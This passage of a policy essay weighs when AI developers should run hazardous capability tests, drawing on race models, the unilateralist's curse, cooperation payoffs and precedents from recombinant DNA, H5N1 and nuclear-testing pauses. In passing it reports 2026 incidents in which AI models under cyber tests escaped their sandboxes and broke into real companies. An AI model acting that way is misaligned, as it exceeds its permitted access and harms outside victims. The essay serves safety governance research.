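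The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on this argument without disclosing it. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but continues partly because others pose the risk anyway, it must explain how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how this affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These checks are useful, although they are carried out mostly by people inside the company.

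OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause within a day or so of its publication. The clause may yet change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Google DeepMind took a similar position in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, writing that it might adopt the framework's protections depending on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

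OpenAI's third condition is the right one, because it concerns the difference OpenAI's own conduct would make. But it is easy to satisfy on paper. Five developers could each weaken their safeguards a little and judge their own contribution too small to matter, even though the combined effect may be large.

These clauses cover safeguards, development and release, not whether to run a hazardous test, but they still affect what a test is worth. In the earlier example, a test became worthless when the developer ignored half of its alarms. It would be just as worthless to a developer that expects to set aside its requirements half the time because of a rival. To justify a hazardous test, a developer should first decide how it would respond to a bad result if a rival had already released a similar model.

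Critics of Anthropic's change also worry about the example it sets. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic can't make. But a developer can hold back without having promised to. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence that a leading developer can act alone despite competition. It is weaker evidence that rivals will follow, and they would need to be able to predict such a pause to plan around it.

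### What rivals learn from published results

To make a rival drop its test, a developer has to share something about its own result. But this may also show the rival how close the race is. Economists and philosophers have studied how that knowledge affects risk.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level and chooses how much safety to aim for. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is one minus its safety level. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much each team minds if another team succeeds safely. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

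In a race between two teams with maximum enmity, capability and safety both run from 0 to 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. More safety makes a team's win more likely to end well but makes winning less likely. These effects balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With three teams, each has a smaller chance of winning and gives up more safety to improve it, which raises the chance of disaster to 67 per cent.

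Now suppose the original two teams both know each other's capability as well as their own. The leader's level of safety can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster is 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1 and 20 per cent with a lead of 0.8. Close races are more common than one-sided ones, so the average over all possible leads is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when the teams knew neither capability. Information makes this race more dangerous on average, but safer in the quarter of cases where the lead is greater than 0.5.

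Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk of disaster a lot. If each team considers a rival's safe success half as good as its own, teams with no information choose full safety, and teams with full information face an average risk of disaster of 42 per cent. The rival then has less to gain by overtaking if doing so makes disaster likely, so the leader can be twice as careful for any given lead.

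In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study a more flexible model of a race, in which the leader doesn't always win. They find that teams have less reason to cut corners when they learn that the gap between them and their rivals is large, whether they are ahead or behind, and more reason when they learn that it is small. Whether publication is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether it reveals a close race.

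These models are very simple. Real companies compete many times, can negotiate, and can sometimes improve safety without losing speed. In the models, everyone also already knows how dangerous the technology is, whereas the purpose of a capability test is to find that out. A published result may give a rival reason to hurry, by showing that it is only slightly behind, but also reason for caution, by showing that its own next model could be dangerous.

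A developer should therefore try to disclose that a model is dangerous without revealing where the developer stands in the race. Reporting only that the model has passed a high threshold, as Shevlane and colleagues propose, does this fairly well, whereas publishing an exact score before release does it badly. But a report this brief may not persuade a rival to cancel its own test. To persuade it, the developer could give the rival more detail in confidence, at the risk of revealing how far ahead it is. In the third case above, sharing is worth 150*q*, so the developer would need to believe that the extra competitive pressure does less harm than that.

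OpenAI accepted this kind of risk when it published the perplexity of a series of its models, a measure of how well they predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Under the race models, he could be right if rivals are far behind or willing to cooperate, but wrong if they discover that they have almost caught up. Perplexity also reveals more about a developer's position in the race than about danger, because it measures general ability rather than what a model can do to a computer network.

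### The argument from China

In American politics, the rival in the replacement argument is usually China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Two days later, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the superhero and China the supervillain. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

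People who take the dangers of AI seriously also make the argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to slow down, but he thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The strongest form of the argument rests on how small the American lead is. In June, *'It's a hurricane warning'* (Nickel and Miller, 2026) put that lead at no more than six to 12 months. If a Chinese developer will soon have the same capability, an American developer that refuses to study it leaves its own country less prepared. The developer may also lose the lead that would let it influence how everyone else handles the danger.

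This gives a limited reason to test. A test of today's best American model shows roughly what a Chinese model might do in six to 12 months, and defenders could use that time to repair software. This warning could be very valuable, and the simple formula leaves it out. In the example, the test would be worthwhile if the warning were worth more than 38. But the argument supports only tests whose results reach people who can act on them. It also supports testing safely, because a model that escapes from an American sandbox or is stolen from an American company doesn't help America compete.

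The argument is weaker as an objection to delay. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which is 3 to 6 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months. AISI took about two months to restart most of its riskiest cyber tests, or between a sixth and a third of such a lead. That is more serious, but stopping tests doesn't reduce the lead unless development or release also has to wait. American officials have themselves accepted some delay, holding up the latest American models for several weeks because they feared hackers would get them, the Washington Post reports. Amodei argued in September that slowing AI progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). His claim is plausible if the lead is a year, but much less so if it is a few weeks.

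The argument also assumes that Chinese developers have the same goals as American ones. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that the race framework oversimplifies both countries' goals. It describes American companies as ahead in large models and software agents, and China as ahead in physical AI and under strong incentives to cut costs and make its own chips. A country with these priorities could still run hazardous tests, but it isn't certain to.

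The test accidents described earlier all involved models from American developers. Those accidents became known only through victims' monitoring and the companies' own disclosures, and others can stay secret, so the record doesn't show whether Chinese developers test more safely or run the same tests with less care. Anyone using the third case to justify an American test needs a reason to think that a Chinese developer is planning a riskier one, and that an American result would stop it. The second part is especially doubtful if the American developer withholds the details from China for security reasons.

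American evaluators can test some Chinese models directly instead of guessing what they can do. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese companies have promoted open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run. Testing these is usually less risky than testing a stronger American model. This access may not last. Sam Bresnick, who studies competition with China at Georgetown University, told Fortune that officials in Beijing seem to be considering whether to keep their country's best models from foreigners.

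### Beliefs about rivals can be self-fulfilling

A developer who makes the replacement argument treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is also watching and may be making the same argument. Suppose two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and each believes the other's chance is 15 per cent. Each thinks it could make the other cancel by testing first, and expects a net gain of 112. If both hurry and test at the same time, neither cancels, and each test has a net loss of 38. Both will then feel they were right about the other, though they would have done better if both had held back.

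Zvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei wants a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic's effort to lead makes others race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. He doesn't think the safety gains justify the acceleration, because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate. Someone more confident in those practices could reasonably disagree, but would still have to count the extra speed as a drawback.

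Developers are also poor judges of which of them is the careful one. The gain of 112 depends on the rival having a 15 per cent chance of an accident. If the rival is more careful than the developer and has a 5 per cent chance, persuading it to cancel saves only 50. The developer's test then has a net gain only if the rival is more than 76 per cent likely to cancel, and that gain is at most 12. The accidents of 2026 give developers reason to doubt their own judgement, because before July Anthropic and OpenAI could each have sincerely described itself as the careful developer. Anthropic had been testing for months before it learned that its models had broken into real companies, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests the day before its agents got back online.

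In an essay published on 30 November, OpenAI acknowledged that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A developer in that position has little basis for claiming that its rivals are more reckless, and it could ask them about their standards before relying on the claim.

Rivals sometimes copy restraint too. When Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. This was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a test or delaying a product, and Altman's statement was only a promise. But he made it within days, without a law or formal agreement.

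## What goes wrong when each developer decides alone?

Even if every developer correctly predicts what its rivals will do and runs a test only when it expects more good than harm, developers can still do badly as a group. The most optimistic developer can end up deciding for everyone, several can take the same risk to learn the same thing, outsiders can bear the losses, and useful tests can go unrun because nobody wants to pay for them. These failures have different remedies, some of which conflict.

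### The most optimistic developer decides

In 1859, Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can take a step alone, and each judges its value separately, the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone, so harmful steps are taken too often.

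They show this with a simple model, which applies to a hazardous test as follows. The test has a true value that nobody knows. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and the developer runs the test if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the test does more harm than good, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer then runs the test only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With *N* developers, the chance that at least one of them runs it is:

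P(at least one test) = 1 − 0.841<sup>*N*</sup>

This is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten. The developers in the model are neither selfish nor careless, and their estimates are right on average, but that average does not affect what happens.

The model counts the harm once, however many developers run the test, which suits harms that can happen only once. If each test can cause a separate accident, the number of tests also matters, and five developers would run an average of 0.8 harmful tests.

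Real developers fit the model only partly. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists the conditions for the curse, which include shared goals and independent decisions. Developers compete, so their goals differ. They also watch each other, so their decisions are not fully independent. Anthropic, for example, stopped its cyber tests after OpenAI's disclosure. If developers all rely on the same flawed argument that a sandbox is safe, they will all make the same mistake, and having more developers will add little to the risk.

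Nevertheless, people do seem to fall for the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants often took a step they thought was only slightly beneficial, even when others might have known more. Their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome sometimes held them back, but they usually still acted too readily. This tendency was weaker when only a few people could act and participants knew the stakes were high. Few companies can test a frontier model, so the curse may be weaker among them than the theoretical model implies.

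### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Someone who wants to serve the common good and could act alone should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The first is to share data and reasoning until developers agree. A developer that sees no danger in a test may not know about a weakness another has found. But talking takes time, developers may not know who else is considering the test, and sometimes the information is itself hazardous. They may also still disagree after hearing everything.

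A developer can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It should ask what the test would be worth if every other developer had decided against it, because only then does its decision determine whether the test happens. In that situation, its estimate is the highest in the group and probably too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be when the true values of possible initiatives vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Under that rule, the chance that at least one of four developers runs the harmful test falls from 50 to 9 per cent. A useful test with a true value of +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

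This correction is hard to make in practice. Bidders in an auction need to make the same one, because the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item, an effect known as the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman in which fully rational buyers would have offered about 3.00, but the participants offered 3.78 on average. In a version without the winner's curse, they offered 2.03, very close to the ideal 2.00. They could evidently work out a good bid, but not allow for what winning would imply about the item's value.

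The last way is to let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer may still believe the test is a good idea, but doesn't run it if the group decides against it. The group could follow an existing law or custom, or take a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each developer can guess how one would turn out. Even a rule that nobody would accept, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action.

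The formula above can be extended to compare these rules for five developers:

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful test (−1) goes ahead | Chance that a useful test (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer can go ahead alone | 58% | 99.99% |
| One arbitrary developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any developer can block the test | 0.01% | 42% |

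The bottom row shows the reverse of the curse. If every developer must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, and a useful test fails to go ahead 58 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore replace a bias towards testing with a bias against it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution.

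A vote corrects random errors but not a shared bias. If every developer wants the results and so overestimates the test's value by 0.5, a majority approves the harmful test 17 per cent of the time instead of 3. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought it a bad idea, and everyone else the decision affects. Following national laws has a similar limit, because the country that most favours a test can still allow it.

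### Does conformity stop too much?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now recognise as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this its main objection, with examples including Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted his fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants others to hold back should point to specific harms instead of a general rule. *Against Multilateralism* (2019) also defends unilateral projects, and mentions gene drives, which spread altered genes through a wild population and might eliminate malaria much faster and more cheaply than anything else.

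Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They add that the curse could have been useful in the past, when other pressures made people too timid, but may no longer be. Neither reply shows that unilateral action has been harmful overall, and the principle is probably a poor guide to life in general.

The case for applying the unilateralist’s curse to hazardous tests is stronger. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) agrees with the theory but thinks that institutions often manage the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages can catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he named future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an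 example of all three. A hazardous test has no later stage to catch the danger, because the accident happens during the test. The forum post also asks for specific harms, which have been easy to name since the break-ins of 2026.

### Five tests for one answer

Developers who all judge a test correctly can still run it too many times. Suppose five developers with similar models each plan the test from the earlier example that has a 2 per cent chance of an accident. Each test has an expected net gain of 42, so each developer has good reason to run it. But if the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is:

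1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> = 9.6 per cent

One shared test would keep the chance of an accident at 2 per cent. If its result were equally useful to all five developers, they would gain 290 in total (five times 62, minus an expected accident loss of 20), compared with 210 from separate tests.

The developers' models differ, so a shared result will usually be worth less to the four that didn't run the test. By the same arithmetic, sharing is still better if the result is worth more than 42 to each of them, or about two-thirds of the value of a result from their own test. That seems realistic for a question such as whether a new attack method works at all, but it is less realistic for how recklessly a particular model behaves, as AISI's incident showed.

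Biologists have faced the same problem. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how two research groups modified H5N1 bird flu around 2011. Their experiments differed but led to the same general conclusion, that the virus could become transmissible between people. The second experiment made the conclusion more reliable, but it created a second opportunity for an accident. Repeating a hazardous test can therefore be worthwhile when the first result is doubtful and a lot depends on it. Developers who don't tell each other about their tests repeat them without considering whether the repetition is worthwhile.

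The chance of at least one accident is lower than 9.6 per cent if the accidents have a common cause, such as a mistake by a shared contractor. But the accidents then happen together, and the expected number is still 0.1. One shared test reduces that number to 0.02.

### Accidents that happen to other people

So far, the example has assumed that a developer counts all the damage from an accident. In the version of the test with a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the expected accident loss is 100 and the result is worth 62, so society as a whole loses 38. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the accident loss counts 10 instead of 100, and sees a gain of 52. The developer makes the right choice only if it expects to bear at least 62 per cent of the loss.

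*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why companies tend to invest too little in preventing this kind of harm. Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product by refusing to buy it, but a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes was never a customer. The victims of the 2026 tests weren't customers either, and any who didn't notice the break-in couldn't claim compensation.

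The gap between a company's expected loss and the total expected damage is widest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000,000 in damage, so the expected damage is 1,000. A company that could pay at most 50,000 would expect to lose only 50. If the result is worth 62 to the company, it expects to gain 12 from a test with an expected net cost to society of 938.

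A developer that ignores harm to outsiders may also test too little. The figure of 62 is based on the developer bearing the whole loss of 1,000 from releasing a dangerous model. If it also expects to bear only a tenth of that loss, it would lose 100 from a dangerous release, the same as the cost of the extra safeguards. It then gains nothing from adding the safeguards, even to a model it knows is dangerous, so the test is worthless to it. A developer will therefore run too many hazardous tests if it expects to bear the losses from bad releases but not from bad tests. If it expects to bear neither, it has little reason to look for dangers at all.

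Companies are not purely selfish. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, treat companies as profit-seekers mainly because they want to study a bad case. They warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, and note that many people at technology companies care a great deal about how their systems affect others.

### Safe tests that nobody pays for

A test result is partly a public good, because many people can use it without using it up. The harmless test described earlier, which finds 80 per cent of dangers, is worth 44 to a developer. Suppose it costs 60 to design and run, and five developers can use the result. Together they would gain 160, but a developer that pays for it alone loses 16, so each would prefer to wait for someone else to do it.

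Each developer sees a gain of 52 from the hazardous test. If all five run it, society loses 190 in total, whereas the harmless test would have produced a gain of 160. This can happen even when every developer has the facts right, because each one ignores the part of a hazardous test's harm, and of a safe test's benefit, that goes to other people.

Secrecy makes the shortage worse. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the strain, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. An AI developer that withholds the details of a test likewise risks limiting who can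 work on defences and leaving its own errors undetected.

### When is it rational to cooperate?

Askell and colleagues ask when a company that looks after its own interests would still cooperate, by which they mean investing enough in safety. Here, cooperating could mean holding back from a hazardous test until it is safer. Let *p* be the probability that the other developer cooperates. Let *a* be the value to the first developer if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if only the other cooperates, and *d* if neither does. It is rational to cooperate when:

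*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

In an example with invented values, two developers each get 50 if both hold back and 10 if both test. If only one tests, it gets 60 and the other loses 20. Both are better off if both hold back than if both test, but each gets more by testing, whatever the other does. Trust alone won't solve this collective action problem while the payoffs stay the same.

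If the payoff from testing alone falls to 40, perhaps because customers object, holding back is rational for a developer that is more than 75 per cent sure the other will do the same. Shifting any one of the four payoffs by a further 20 in favour of holding back reduces the necessary confidence to 50 per cent. Askell and colleagues call these shifts shared upside (*a* rises), low exposure (*b* rises), low advantage (*c* falls) and shared downside (*d* falls). Their fifth factor is high trust, which means a higher *p*.

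Exposure is probably the easiest to reduce for hazardous tests, because a developer that holds back alone loses less if it can get a similar result from a substitute test or from somebody else. Trust is harder to build, but companies deal with each other repeatedly, so each can reward or punish what the other did last time. Askell and colleagues expect both trust and distrust to reinforce themselves, and close competition to make cooperation harder.

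They admit that their division into cooperating and defecting is too simple. A company may break an agreement by accident, or it may be unclear what counts as a breach. Anthropic, for example, wrongly believed that its cyber tests were cut off from the internet, so it would have unknowingly broken any promise to keep them offline. A rival that took this for cheating might have abandoned the agreement.

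Theorists disagree about how much the risk of a shared disaster encourages restraint. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that risk affects every competitor's payoff equally, so it has no effect on whether they wait, however large it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that restraint can be in a country's own interest if it considers ruin worse than losing the race. This more hopeful result seems to fit hazardous tests better, because a developer that holds back usually removes its own chance of an accident.

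### Fewer tests, more tests or shared results

The unilateralist's curse and the neglect of outsiders both lead to too many hazardous tests, but developers can correct only the first by consulting each other. If five developers each see a gain of 52 from a test that causes society a loss of 38, all five will vote for it. They have no collective action problem, because the test benefits all of them. To correct the neglect of outsiders, either developers have to bear more of the damage or the people at risk need a say in the decision.

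The neglect of safe tests is a reason to test more, and duplication is a reason to share results. But sharing results without sharing costs would make the neglect worse, because a developer that can get a result free has even less reason to pay for a test. If the five developers split the cost of the harmless test, each would pay 12 and gain 32, which is still less than the 52 each expects to gain from the hazardous test. They would prefer the harmless test only if each had to bear more than 30 per cent of the losses from its own accidents, so an agreement to share tests may depend on who bears those losses.

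## How have other sciences agreed to hold back dangerous experiments?

Agreements to hold back from experiments are rare. Influenza researchers suspended some of their work in January 2012. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) cites only one earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States, a halt to some genetic engineering in the 1970s. Both cases are famous because scientists did hold back, so they are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

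An older attempt failed within weeks. Time's *Doomsday* describes how a few physicists asked their colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data, to keep it from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April it published an estimate of how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, which helps show whether a chain reaction is possible. American physicists who had been holding back similar results then published them.

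### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They copied the new molecules inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

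Several laboratories could have done such experiments alone. The letter's 11 signers included inventors of the technique, so they were giving up work of their own. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. They said the moratorium should end once somebody had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading.

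Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, and many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what should follow it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

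They described four levels of containment. The lowest was ordinary good practice, such as not eating in the laboratory. The highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Even at the highest level, they ruled out a few experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Precautions were to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more about the risks.

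The scientists also wanted a second barrier: bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought such bacteria could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and agreed to share them freely. Anyone relying on a weakened strain would first have to test rigorously that it was weak. A laboratory leak and an unexpectedly hardy bacterium are largely separate failures, so the two barriers give independent protection that a sandbox often lacks. AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because the ability that lets a model break out of a test is often the one they want to measure.

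In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules modeled on the Asilomar guidelines. NIH could withhold grants from scientists who broke them. It had no such power over private companies, though many promised to comply. NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared.

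The timing probably helped, because a moratorium would have been much harder to agree on once companies had products to protect. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that there had "as yet been no practical application" of the technique. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech a year after Asilomar.

### The bird flu researchers' pause

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The two research groups mentioned earlier, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could become able to spread between mammals. They altered viruses until the viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. This work is the closest parallel to a hazardous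 AI test, because the researchers showed that a dangerous virus was possible by making one.

The virus already existed when Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011, so an agreement could cover only later experiments. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the viruses they had already made. No government had ordered the pause, but CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that Fouchier acknowledged they were worried a government might step in.

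The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. In February, a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing it until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for the work. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that researchers with their own government's approval should not have to wait for every other country. By then, Canada required the highest level of containment for such viruses, while a Dutch commission had accepted a lower one.

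In January 2013, 40 scientists declared an end to the pause in research on modified H5N1 viruses. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called this "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* was more favorable to the pause but agreed that such an assessment was missing. The researchers had asked only for time to explain their work and let governments review it, so they could claim to have met that aim without settling whether the benefits justified the risks. They also wanted to resume the research.

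In their letter, quoted in Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, the researchers said the benefits outweighed the risks "because the risk exists in nature" that such a virus may emerge. This resembles the replacement argument, except that the danger might come from nature instead of a human rival. In both cases, the experiment adds its own risk, so the flu research is worthwhile only if the result helps people prepare for the natural virus.

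When the pause ended, Fouchier planned to resume some of his work within weeks because NIH did not fund it. Kawaoka had to wait for American rules. The voluntary agreement had stopped both of them, but the US government held back only the work it funded.

### Who decides which experiments are too dangerous?

In February 2013, the US government issued rules under which it would fund this kind of H5N1 experiment only if the project met seven criteria. One was that no safer method could answer the same question. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers another criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. It allowed researchers to create a virus only if the virus could also arise naturally. Otherwise, they would be studying a threat that was likely to exist only because they had made it.

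In 2014, American government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an experiment like Fouchier's, but they made official assurances about safety less convincing. One group of scientists wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had quantified the risks. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such assessments are hard to make accurately because research often has unexpected benefits.

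In October 2014, the U.S. government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. It planned a year of deliberation, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), but NIH did not lift the pause until December 2017. The pause had exceptions, and NIH's director said afterwards that the agency had funded some gain-of-function work throughout, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

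The review system that replaced the pause covered research that people could "reasonably" anticipate would create a potential pandemic pathogen. Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result beforehand. Epstein answers that if reviewers needed that certainty, researchers would have to finish an experiment to learn whether they should have started it. AI developers can't know the result of a hazardous test beforehand either, so they also have to rely on a forecast.

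Over the next seven years, only four projects went through this review. The reviewers approved two with changes, allowed the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed. Researchers and their funders had to judge whether a project needed review, and both had reasons to decide that it didn't.

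The latest policy is much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It covers work with a substantial risk of, for example, making a biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if this could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review borderline projects before they are funded, and may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their projects aren't covered. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly appears to fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

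Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as forbidding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts fear that the policy, expected to take effect in mid-November, will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Even some supporters of tighter rules worry that its wording is vague (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). That worry is reasonable, because whether an experiment is banned or reviewed depends on whether its risk is "substantial" or merely possible.

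The policy also states that the government would need a new law to stop privately funded work. It requires institutions that take federal life-science money to report such experiments even when someone else pays for them. Institutions that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight and warned that refusing may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

### Nuclear testing

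Biologists could at least treat each other as colleagues. The countries that tested nuclear weapons in the 1950s were preparing for war with one another, but they still agreed on some limits.

After the Castle Bravo accident of 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped in late 1958 while they negotiated, but they had no treaty and no inspections. France, which had not joined them, exploded its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing with almost no warning. It set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest ever exploded, which suggests it had been preparing during the moratorium.

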